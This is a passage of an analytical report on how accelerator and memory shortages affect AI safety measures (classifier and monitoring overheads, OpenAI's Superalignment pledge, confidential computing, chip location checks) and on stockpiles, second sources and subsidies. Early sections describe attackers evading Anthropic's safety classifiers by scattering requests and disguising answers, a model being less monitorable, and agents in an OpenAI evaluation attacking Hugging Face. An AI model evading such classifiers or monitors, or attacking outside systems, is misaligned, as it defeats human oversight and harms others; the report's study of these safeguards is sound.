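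Anthropic estimated the 23.7 percent from token counts rather than measuring accelerator use. It sampled 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges and counted the tokens that each classifier would have to read and write. A separate post on Anthropic's alignment research blog gives a similar figure, about 25 percent, for using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku model to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The first system also had weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through harmless text, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The team at Anthropic responded with a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together. It was harder to evade but used 50 percent more computing power than the original pair of classifiers.

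They then reduced the computation needed in two steps. First, a classifier that needs little computation screened all the traffic and passed about 10 percent of it to a better one. Improvements to the better classifier alone reduced computation threefold. Then they replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the protected model already produces while writing its answer. For a mid-sized Google model, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage.

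| System | Cost relative to the first version | Implied overhead | Serious weaknesses per million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 23.7% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 35.6% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 6.6% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.1 |

The overheads in the table assume that the first version added 23.7 percent here too. The last overhead fits Anthropic's statement that the new system adds about 1 percent. The attack results are less precise, because they come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discovered weaknesses. The differences between the last three systems could easily be chance, but there is no sign that those with lower overheads protect less.

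This is a large saving, but it applies only to guarding against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also isn't clear that a shortage contributed to it. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first version's computing requirements and refusals limited its deployment, which would have been a good reason to improve it even if accelerators had been plentiful.

### What it costs to monitor agents

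Monitoring a model that acts on its own takes more computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20 percent as much as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies widely by workload. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. On 7 August, after deciding that its newer GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools. Monitoring also takes up staff time and interrupts work, because staff have 30 minutes to establish that a flag is a false alarm and are otherwise expected to pause the activity.

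OpenAI later began to monitor its customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's safety overview for the model says this comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no percentage. The system resembles the internal one, so 20 percent may be a reasonable guess, though customers' tasks could differ a lot from training runs.

A probe can learn to recognise talk of nerve agents from many labelled examples, but AI agents can misbehave in more varied ways, and a monitor may have to follow a long series of actions to notice. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from these figures that OpenAI's engineers are twenty times less efficient than Anthropic's. OpenAI might still save a lot of computing power by using a first stage that needs little of it. But OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than Sol, which could make low-compute monitoring harder.

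No comparable percentages seem to exist for evaluations, interpretability or alignment research. The attacks on Anthropic's four systems give a rough idea of how much computing power one type of evaluation needs. The testers made about 1.7 million attempts. Assuming each attempt used 10,000 tokens and an accelerator handled 1,000 tokens a second, they would have needed about 4,700 accelerator-hours, or less than half an hour on 10,000 accelerators. The testers' time was probably scarcer than computing power, since they spent more than 1,700 hours on the last system alone. Evaluations in which agents work on tasks for hours could need far more computing power.

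### What a fixed fleet loses

Let o be the safety overhead as a fraction of the work it protects. If a company can't get any more accelerators, the fraction of its former requests that it can still serve is:

$$\frac{1}{1+o}$$

An overhead of 23.7 percent reduces the number of requests the company can serve by 19 percent, because 1/1.237 is about 0.81. An overhead of 20 percent reduces it by 17 percent, and an overhead of 1 percent reduces it by 1 percent. If the company protects only part of its work, the overhead shrinks in proportion. Monitoring half of all inference at an overhead of 20 percent adds 10 percent overall and reduces the number of requests by 9 percent.

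Suppose, using invented prices, that a company runs 10,000 accelerators, each of which rents for $3 an hour and brings in $9 an hour from customers. If more accelerators are available, the company can offset a 23.7 percent overhead from safety measures by renting another 2,370 for $7,110 an hour. If none are available, it has to turn away 19 percent of its work and loses about $17,200 an hour, 2.4 times as much. In a shortage, the right price for safety work is therefore based on the accelerators' shadow price, the revenue that one more would bring in, rather than on their rent.

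Average revenue somewhat overstates the loss, because a company that has to turn customers away can start with free users or those who pay the least. It may also be able to charge the remaining customers more. The loss also depends on the time of day, since accelerators that are idle at night can run evaluations without displacing customers.

When memory is scarce, research that makes classifiers more efficient can make up for some of the hardware a company can't buy. With an overhead of 1 percent instead of 23.7, the fleet in the example can serve 22 percent more requests. To get the same increase with the older classifiers, the company would need about 2,250 more accelerators, which would contain 18,000 HBM stacks at eight per accelerator.

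### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Classifiers and monitors use a fairly predictable amount of computing power, but an AI company has to decide how much to give its alignment researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years, but disbanded the team less than a year later.

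Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for GPUs, even though the team's total budget never came close to 20 percent. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Giving researchers the oldest chips makes commercial sense in a shortage, because customers will pay less to use those chips.

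The terms of the pledge were also vague. One of Fortune's sources, quoted by Quartz, said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. Because the percentage referred to the computing power secured by mid-2023, the promised amount would also become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added more. If the total tripled in a year, 5 percent of the original amount would be 1.7 percent of the new total. On that reading, the most generous to OpenAI, a share of 1 to 2 percent might not be far below the promise, but this wouldn't explain why the company kept refusing the team's requests.

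Later figures don't show how any company divides its computing power. OpenAI reports the computing power used for monitoring as a percentage of that used by the work it monitors, but not what share of its work is monitored. Anthropic's 1 percent covers running the classifiers but not training or testing them. Google DeepMind has also described how it screens traffic, but does not seem to have published how much extra computing power this takes. A company could also report almost any safety share by choosing what to count. For instance, reinforcement learning that makes a model more obedient is arguably both safety work and product development.

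### What outside researchers can use

Researchers outside AI companies can send questions to a commercial model, sometimes with free credits, and study its answers. They generally can't see the numbers inside it, so they couldn't have built Anthropic's probe for Claude. For that kind of work they need an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and accelerators to run it on.

A well-funded group can afford to run such a model. The 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up at least 800 gigabytes at four bits each. Three B300s could barely hold them, and a fourth would leave room for the KV cache. Four would cost $14,400 a month at an assumed $5 an hour each. Training experiments cost much more. An experiment that used 1 percent of the computing time needed to train DeepSeek-V3 would take about 28,000 GPU hours, or $84,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

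A university has no customer revenue to lose in a shortage, but it pays the market rent, so its budget buys fewer hours when rents rise. It also has no reserved capacity to fall back on. A shortage may therefore add to Marciniak's worry about independent safety testing, but there is no published count of the experiments that researchers abandoned for lack of accelerators.

### Confidential computing

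Some safeguards are built into the hardware. The owner of a data centre, or an intruder with enough access, can normally read the models and conversations on its servers. Confidential computing protects them by isolating a program and its data from the rest of the machine and encrypting what leaves the isolated area. It also provides attestation, a signed report from the hardware about which software it loaded. A developer could use confidential computing to make its model's parameters harder to steal. In principle, a regulator could use attestation to confirm that a company is running an approved monitor, without reading customers' conversations.

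Confidential computing doesn't need a new chip, because Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already support it. In 2026, two teams measured how much it slows Blackwell chips by running the same work with and without it. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a B300 did arithmetic at 99.8 percent of its normal speed but served 13 to 27 percent less text. The slowdown comes from the connection between the GPU and the server's main processor, where data has to pass through an encrypted staging area. This reduced the transfer rate from about 55 to 11 gigabytes a second, and every transfer, however small, has a fixed delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reviews earlier studies of Nvidia's previous generation, which also identified data transfer as an important source of the slowdown.

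A fixed delay reduces throughput by a larger percentage on a faster chip. If generating a token takes 20 milliseconds of calculation and confidential computing adds 2, throughput falls by 9 percent. On a chip three times as fast, the calculation takes 6.7 milliseconds but the delay is still 2, so throughput falls by 23 percent. Yin and Wang measured a similar pattern, with losses of about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell chip and 26 percent on the B300.

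Better software can remove most of the loss. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of it in one test by changing a single setting, and up to 92 percent with a small patch when the server was busy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of 30 to 40 percent in some tests with standard software, but only 1 to 3 percent after tuning. One of the tuning methods is to bundle the steps for each token into a single instruction. In a simplified test with about 180 steps, the protected GPU took 2.4 times as long as an unprotected one when it received the steps separately, and 1.04 times as long when they were bundled.

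The two papers' results are therefore closer together than their headline figures. If the best patch worked everywhere, the losses Yin and Wang measured would shrink to 1 or 2 percent. Most of their results come from single runs, though, and both teams work for companies with an interest in confidential computing (Phala and Confidential.ai), so independent measurements would be useful. Neither paper tests whether the protection would stop an attacker. Yin and Wang also point out that when several GPUs work together, the attestation doesn't cover the software that controls the links between them.

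The slowdown is harder to reduce in training. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent when training on eight GPUs, all of it from encrypting the data the GPUs exchange. As with DeepSeek's H800s, the slowdown is greatest where chips have to communicate.

If a company used all these protections, their combined overhead would reduce the number of requests a fixed fleet of chips could serve. With 1 percent overhead for classifiers, 20 percent for monitoring and a 3 percent loss from confidential computing, the fleet would serve about 20 percent fewer requests. With the 2025 classifiers and the largest loss in Yin and Wang's paper, it would serve 49 percent fewer. Most of the difference between these two reductions comes from engineering, which needs no additional chips.

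### Why few suppliers make safeguards easier to introduce

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI more easily through its hardware than through data or algorithms. Accelerators are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Training a leading model takes so many accelerators that it is hard to hide. So few companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them that a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of firms to find out who is buying computing power, influence who gets it and enforce rules on its use. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

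The same chokepoints that put buyers at risk are useful to regulators. If Nvidia adds a safeguard to its next accelerator, most of the world's new AI computing power will have it within a few years. If there were fifty manufacturers, a government would have to persuade all of them, and some buyers would look for one that refused.

But a dominant vendor can also refuse, leaving no other supplier to ask. In 2025 some policymakers proposed that accelerators have a switch to disable them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected the idea, saying that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. This American encryption chip of the 1990s was designed to let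 the government read messages, and it failed after a researcher found a flaw and few people wanted to buy it. The argument has some force, since a switch that could disable thousands of accelerators would be a valuable target for attackers.

### Location checks

A location check is a more modest safeguard, meant to catch smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which trusted servers at known places send the chip messages, and the chip returns replies signed with its cryptographic identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying its identity.

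Network signals travel slower than light and rarely in straight lines, so the location estimate is less exact. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border. The check also cannot identify who is using a chip over the internet. Signing a few messages should take almost none of an accelerator's time, so the safety overhead is close to zero.

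Nvidia has softened its position on tracking chips, which an industry group it belongs to had called untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate about export controls, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the free software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small number for Nvidia, which had at least 600,000 unsold H20s in 2025.

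Fleet Intelligence runs on the server and sends data to Nvidia but does not control the chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports three generations of GPU but provides cryptographic attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Rubin. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so it lacks this attestation. Nvidia has not said when the requirement for foreign neoclouds starts or exactly how it will verify locations.

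Congress may soon require something similar of every vendor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the sponsors describe it as mandating location verification. However, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote switches. It accepted existing business practices as security mechanisms and let the Commerce Department waive some of the rules.

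In November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, and the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December all the necessary congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final bill. The act was not yet law at that point, but it will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. It would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", and its effect will depend largely on how strictly the Commerce Department defines the second option.

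China objects to such features. In 2025 its internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, claiming that the chip could report its location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this. The regulator may have been sincerely worried, but the accusation also helped Beijing push Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips. An American law requiring tracking would make the accusation easier to believe, and might persuade buyers in other countries to look for alternatives too.

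When accelerators are scarce, a customer who has waited months for them is unlikely to turn them down over a tracking program. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" but that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get their GPUs approved. Governments may therefore find it easier to introduce safeguards during a shortage than after one.

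### Does scarcity squeeze safety work or buy time for it?

The fixed-fleet example makes it plausible that scarcity limits safety work, because in a shortage a company gives up more for each accelerator its safety team uses. OpenAI's refusal of its Superalignment team's requests for GPUs when they were hard to get is consistent with this. But Fortune's sources blamed OpenAI's preference for launching products, and that explanation fits too. With enough GPUs for everyone, OpenAI would have had no reason to refuse, but in a shortage it had to choose which teams got them, and it chose according to its priorities.

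OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the idea that scarce computing power simply squeezes out safety measures. It added monitoring with an overhead of roughly 20 percent in a year when memory, packaging and advanced logic were all short. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, after agents in one of its evaluations had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. The attack and the fear of Astra's cyber abilities evidently mattered more to OpenAI than the price of accelerators. Scarcity may still have squeezed less urgent research, about which OpenAI has published much less.

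The opposite claim is that a shortage gives researchers more time to work out how to make models safe, because developers who can't get enough accelerators take longer to build more dangerous ones. How much the extra time helps depends on whether the research needs people or accelerators.

Suppose a developer would reach a certain level of AI capability in two years, and halving its computing power would delay this to three. Researchers who mainly need time to think would get 50 percent more of it. A team that needs accelerators and keeps a fixed share of them would have half as many for three years, giving it 25 percent less total computing power than it would have had in two. If the company also halved the team's share, the total would be 63 percent less. A shortage would therefore help theoretical work and legislation the most, and could easily set back interpretability research on large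 models.

Some of the extra time may be lost later. Developers respond to a shortage by making their training more efficient, as DeepSeek did, and when supply recovers they have both the better methods and the chips. Progress could then be faster than it would have been without the shortage, just when the safety teams are catching up.

No published study appears to separate the effect of scarcity from that of company priorities. Doing so would require monthly figures for the computing power a developer gave to safety, products and research, before and after a change in supply that the developer didn't cause, such as a data centre opening late because the power company had not connected it. If the share for safety fell during the delay and recovered afterwards, scarcity would be the likely reason. If it stayed low after the data centre opened, the company's priorities would be a better explanation.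 Developers presumably keep such records for their own planning, but none publishes them.

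## Stockpiles, second sources and subsidies: what policy has achieved

A policy to relieve a shortage helps only if it delivers the scarce input before engineers redesign their products to need less of it or suppliers build new capacity anyway. Accelerator makers release a new design every year or two, so a policy for memory or packaging has to work quickly. A policy for gallium can take longer, because a new source takes about four years to build.

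### A year of gallium and a year of accelerators

American companies reported using 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025). Imports of the less pure grade cost $288 a kilogram in 2023. Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026) puts gallium and germanium prices at 9 to 10 times their 2023 levels, which would make that grade about $2,740 a kilogram. A year's use would then cost $52 million, or perhaps $80 million if all of it were the purer grade.

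By Epoch AI's estimate, the four largest American chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, a thousand times as much. That is a low figure for a year of accelerator purchases, because finished accelerators sell for far more than their parts. The table assumes interest of 5 percent and that accelerators lose a third of their value each year:

| | A year of US gallium use | A year of accelerator components |
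|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $52 million | $52 billion |
| Interest per year | $2.6 million | $2.6 billion |
| Loss from ageing in the first year | Almost none | $17 billion |

Gallium could also become cheaper, but even a 90 percent fall in price would cost the owner only $47 million. HBM loses value because chip designers switch to newer generations of it. Memory stacks bought for Nvidia's Blackwell chips won't work in Rubin, which needs HBM4. Finished accelerators remain useful for longer, but anyone who buys them for an emergency would do better to run them in the meantime.

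A mineral reserve could cover the years it takes to build a new source. China began to restrict gallium in 2023, and a Greek plant intended to supply Europe should start production in 2027 and reach full output in 2028. A reserve equal to five years of American gallium use would hold 95,000 kilograms and would have cost $37 million at the 2022 import price of $394 a kilogram.

USGS (2026) estimates that American companies that use gallium hold 3,400 kilograms of it, enough for about 65 days. Between 2021 and 2024, 18 percent of US gallium metal imports came directly from China. If only those imports stopped, the stocks could replace them for about a year. US dependence on China is probably greater than that share suggests, since refiners in Canada, Japan and Germany may also rely on Chinese metal.

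T-glass would also be affordable to stockpile, since Nittobo's whole electronic materials business had sales of only $266 million in 2025. But filling a reserve now would take cloth from substrate makers that are already short of it.

### What governments keep in reserve

The US National Defense Stockpile dates from 1939, and the law reserves it for national defence, so a chip maker couldn't draw on it in an ordinary shortage. The Atlantic Council's *Can Project Vault fortify the US industrial base against mineral chokepoints?* cites a 2023 assessment that valued the stockpile's materials at $912.3 million. They would cover less than half of the military's shortfalls in a national emergency such as a long war with China, and less than 10 percent of essential civilian shortfalls. Much of the material is ore that still needs refining.

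The stockpile had germanium but no gallium when China announced its controls in 2023. F-35 fighters were delivered without their new radars in 2026, which the Atlantic Council attributes to a delay in obtaining gallium. A new radar can be late for many reasons, but if gallium was the cause here, a small reserve might have prevented the delay.

The reserve would also have to hold gallium in a form that manufacturers can use, because a company that buys finished wafers abroad can't do much with gallium metal. USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information* reports that 79 percent of the gallium used in the United States is in wafers of gallium compounds.

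The Pentagon has prioritized buying other materials. In 2025 its logistics agency sought $1 billion for critical materials, including $500 million for cobalt and $245 million for antimony. According to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026), the government's plan for fiscal 2025 allowed it to sell up to 5,000 kilograms of germanium and buy none. China banned exports of the metal to the United States early in that fiscal year, probably after officials had drawn up the plan.

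Congress also sold much of the stockpile after the Cold War to relieve the budget, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *Project Vault and the New Era of US Strategic Mineral Stockpiling*. It ordered the sale of the federal helium reserve in Texas too, and the industrial gas company Messer took over in June 2024, about twenty months before Qatar's helium plants stopped. The underground store still exists, but the government can no longer decide who gets its helium in a shortage. A public reserve would mainly have benefited smaller firms and hospitals, since large chipmakers outbid other buyers without such help.

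Japan has kept a reserve of rare metals since 1983. The target was 60 days of national use, but in 2020 Japan raised it to as much as 180 days for the metals most at risk. It keeps the actual quantities secret. Even 180 days is far too short to build a refinery, but it gives manufacturers time to qualify another supplier or diplomats time to settle a dispute.

Japan also paid for new supply. After China's 2010 embargo, a state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into the Australian rare-earth producer Lynas, which opened a processing plant in Malaysia about two years later. The plant came too late to help during the embargo, but Japan had a non-Chinese supplier when China restricted rare earths again in 2025.

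### Project Vault

On 2 February 2026, the US Export-Import Bank announced Project Vault, a new American reserve of raw materials for civilian manufacturers (EXIM, 2026). An independently governed partnership would store the materials in the United States. The bank is lending up to $10 billion, more than twice its previous largest commitment, according to the Atlantic Council. Private investors are supposed to add almost $2 billion.

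Mondaq's *Breaking China's Stranglehold* names Google, Boeing and General Motors among the participants in the reserve. Each company agrees to buy particular materials at a set price and pays for the loan and storage. It can use its own materials in normal times if it replaces them, and can draw on the entire reserve during a major disruption. The companies that benefit therefore pay most of the cost, but small firms that can't afford to join may be left out.

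The project took months to organise. In April, Kitco reported that the first part of the financing had not yet closed (*US Project Vault aims to close first funding tranche soon, official says*, 2026). In July, the administration chose Brett Lambert, a former Pentagon official, to lead the project (Stevenson, *Trump taps former Pentagon official to lead critical minerals stockpile*, 2026). The commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria joined on 23 September.

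Much of the $1 billion that Glencore and Mercuria have reportedly committed to the US minerals reserve seems to be public credit. Baskaran (2026), in *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*, describes the $1 billion as the two companies' commitment, and Sinha (2026), in *Mercuria commits $500 million to US strategic minerals reserve initiative*, attributes half of it to Mercuria. But Jamasmie (2026), in *Glencore to help build US minerals stockpile with $500M government financing*, reports that Glencore received its $500 million commitment from the Export-Import Bank, and Ámbito's *Minerales críticos* describes bank-backed financing that lets both traders buy minerals for the reserve.

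Mercuria delivered 12,000 tonnes of Congolese copper in October, according to Reuters' *Mercuria livre 12 000 tonnes de cuivre provenant de la RDC*. The metals-market service SMM calls it the first trial shipment. Copper has the least concentrated supply of the minerals that Akimitsu compares at every stage from reserves to refining. At an assumed $13,000 a tonne, the shipment is worth $156 million, enough to pay for three years of American gallium use. The project also covers gallium, but it does not seem to have announced a gallium delivery.

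The purpose of the reserve is also unsettled. The bank's chairman, John Jovanovic, has said it was "designed not to be a stockpile alone" and should also help finance processing and long-term supply contracts. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* argues that no public decisions had settled what kind of instrument the project is. A reserve for emergencies should hold what is hardest to replace, while one that supports new mines should buy what those mines produce.

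Defence companies worry that the reserve will compete with them for scarce metals. MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) quotes the Aerospace Industries Association urging the government to "proceed with caution". The bank replies that the reserve will absorb shocks. Both could be right at different times, because a reserve takes metal off the market while it fills and returns it later. Buying 95 tonnes of gallium at once would take about a tenth of a year's world production.

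### Second sources for memory and packaging

Reserves are of little use for HBM, so buyers need another supplier. Samsung announced its 12-high HBM3E in February 2024, but the memory reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025. Earlier reports had blamed the delay on heat and power consumption. SK Hynix began mass-producing the same type of memory in September 2024, which gave it about a year's lead.

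By the time Samsung qualified as Nvidia's third supplier, after SK Hynix and Micron, Nvidia was already preparing to move to the next generation of memory, HBM4. The work still had some value, because Samsung was supplying similar memory to AMD, and what it learned probably helped with HBM4.

Second sources for packaging are more varied. SPIL and Amkor can perform some steps in TSMC's CoWoS process, which relieves a shortage without requiring a completely new package. Intel offers its own process, EMIB, and has a large packaging plant in New Mexico. Designers who choose EMIB must arrange the dies around its silicon bridges, so EMIB is mainly an option for their next product.

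Buyers sometimes pay for new capacity themselves. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 percent of ASML for €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research, much of it on EUV lithography. They were paying to get EUV machines sooner, not to create a second supplier. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume around 2019. The money helped create a machine that nobody else could make, which strengthened the industry's best-known chokepoint.

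Customers' offers to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines follow the same logic. A customer that pays for a new line takes on part of the risk that demand will fall before the line earns back its cost. SK Hynix might still refuse, since the customer would presumably want guaranteed memory at an agreed price, and a sold-out supplier may prefer to remain free to choose its buyers. Epoch AI describes the offers only as reported, and supply is expected to stay tight through 2027 in any case.

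### Subsidised factories

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US government $39 billion for chip factories, on top of a tax credit for investment. Japan and Europe have paid large grants too. These are some of the main projects:

| Plant | Product | Public support | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm logic first, then 3 nm | $6.6 billion | First plant since late 2024 |
| Micron, Idaho and New York | DRAM | About $6.2 billion | Idaho planned from mid-2027 |
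| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Up to $458 million | Planned for 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Up to $407 million | Planned for 2028 |
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto | 12 to 28 nm logic | Up to ¥476 billion | Since late 2024 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm logic | More than ¥1.7 trillion | Planned for 2027 |
| TSMC and partners, Dresden | 12 to 28 nm logic | €5 billion | Planned for late 2027 |

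TSMC's first Arizona plant is the clearest success for AI. TSMC announced it in May 2020 and started production about four and a half years later, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. Because the announcement came two years before the CHIPS Act became law, the subsidy can't be the only reason the plant exists. But TSMC was already counting on public support, so the subsidy may have kept the project going or made it larger.

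Blackwell dies made at TSMC's Arizona plant still have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, at least until the planned American packaging plants are ready. The Arizona plant gives Nvidia a second location for making its dies but not a second supplier, because TSMC also owns the plant in Taiwan. If a blockade cut off Taiwan, the Arizona dies would probably pile up until Nvidia redesigned the package for Intel's process or Amkor's plant opened.

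Intel received some of the largest American awards. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of the grants it had promised Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. Intel has started production on its most advanced process in Arizona, mostly for its own processors. It could eventually give chip designers the second source for logic that they want, if they are willing to spend years adapting to its technology.

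The plants that TSMC runs or backs in Japan and Germany make older types of chip, mainly for cars, cameras and industry. They may prevent a repeat of the car-chip shortage but won't produce logic dies for leading accelerators. Intel abandoned a planned factory in Magdeburg for which Germany had offered about €10 billion, and the EU's auditors expect Europe to have 11.7 percent of the world chip market in 2030, below the 20 percent target.

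South Korea mostly uses tax credits, and their effect is hard to identify because Samsung and SK Hynix already had strong reasons to expand HBM production during the AI boom. They would have built at least some of the new lines without a credit.

None of these subsidies has relieved the memory shortage of 2026. The American plants will not add more DRAM and HBM packaging until 2027 and 2028, whereas Nvidia reportedly halved the memory modules of its Vera processor within months of seeing suppliers' plans. Blaming the CHIPS Act for this is not quite fair, since Congress passed it before the boom and was more worried about car chips and an attack on Taiwan. A finished factory in Arizona would be worth much more during a loss of supply that lasted years than it is now.

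### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the supply chain for AI less dependent on China. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Taiwan, which makes most of the leading logic dies and packages, did not sign the original declaration.

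The declaration covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and its members agree to cooperate on investment and on protecting sensitive technology. It isn't legally binding. It doesn't require members to produce, buy or share a set quantity of gallium or HBM in a shortage, and it sets no penalty for keeping scarce supplies at home.

An agreement like Pax Silica could still be useful. If Japan and the United States coordinated their reserves, for example, they might avoid bidding against each other for the same metal. Governments that already meet regularly may also find it easier to agree to share supplies in an emergency. But so far no extra supply of a scarce chip input can be traced to Pax Silica, and some of the projects officials might attribute to it would have gone ahead anyway.

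### The case for leaving it to the market

The history of memory chips is the strongest warning against subsidies. Some twenty companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, but repeated gluts drove most of them out. Japan rescued the memory maker Elpida with public money in 2009, but the company went bankrupt in 2012. During another glut in 2023, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. Howell sees a risk that the present HBM shortage will lead to overcapacity again. If today's subsidised plants open just as demand weakens, they could push out another supplier and leave the market more concentrated.

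The rescue of Elpida failed as an investment, but the company's Hiroshima plant is still operating. Micron bought Elpida in 2013 and still makes DRAM at the plant, where it also plans to make HBM. A government that mainly wants to preserve capacity may regard that as a partial success, although taxpayers paid for a benefit that went largely to an American company.

Markets have adjusted a good deal without government help. TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity by more than two-thirds in a year to meet customer demand. One optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use in 18 months, and Kitco reports that some chip makers are replacing gallium arsenide with indium phosphide. Akimitsu finds that manufacturers usually use less of a scarce metal rather than abandon it. They use nearly 30 percent less rare earth per unit than in 2010, and the US Department of Energy estimates that doubling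 the price would reduce the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 percent.

The consultancy Project Blue estimates that China still produced 98.9 percent of primary gallium in 2025, two years after it began to restrict exports. Akimitsu explains why high prices alone may not change this. A new refinery needs raw material and committed buyers, and it has to compete with an established producer that has lower costs from years of experience and can cut its price until the newcomer fails. Individual buyers have little reason to pay extra for a safer supplier, since most of the benefit would go to others.

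The aluminium company Metlen plans to produce 50 tonnes of gallium a year in Greece, which it says would cover Europe's current demand. The European Investment Bank is providing €90 million towards a €295.5 million investment that also includes bauxite and alumina. But Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that European customers have been reluctant to sign long-term contracts. An American technology company has bought about a quarter of the planned output.

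A bigger plant won't necessarily end the shortage either. S&P Global expects demand for gallium, roughly 1,000 tonnes in 2025, to grow by about 12 percent a year. The increase in the first year would be about 120 tonnes, more than twice the Greek plant's eventual output.

Akimitsu recommends a guaranteed purchase or a price floor where a refinery could compete if it survived its first years. Where nobody can rebuild supply soon, Akimitsu recommends stockpiles. Studies of industrial policy in South Korea and the Tennessee Valley found gains that lasted after support ended, though the best estimates of the overall benefit are modest.

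A price floor for gallium could cost little. If a new plant needs $400 a kilogram to stay in business and China responds by cutting the world price to $250, the government would pay the plant $150 a kilogram, or $7.5 million a year for 50 tonnes. Guaranteeing a new memory plant's sales through a glut could cost far more. Such a plant can cost more than $10 billion to build, and the government could lose over $750 million in one bad year, more than 100 years of the gallium payments.
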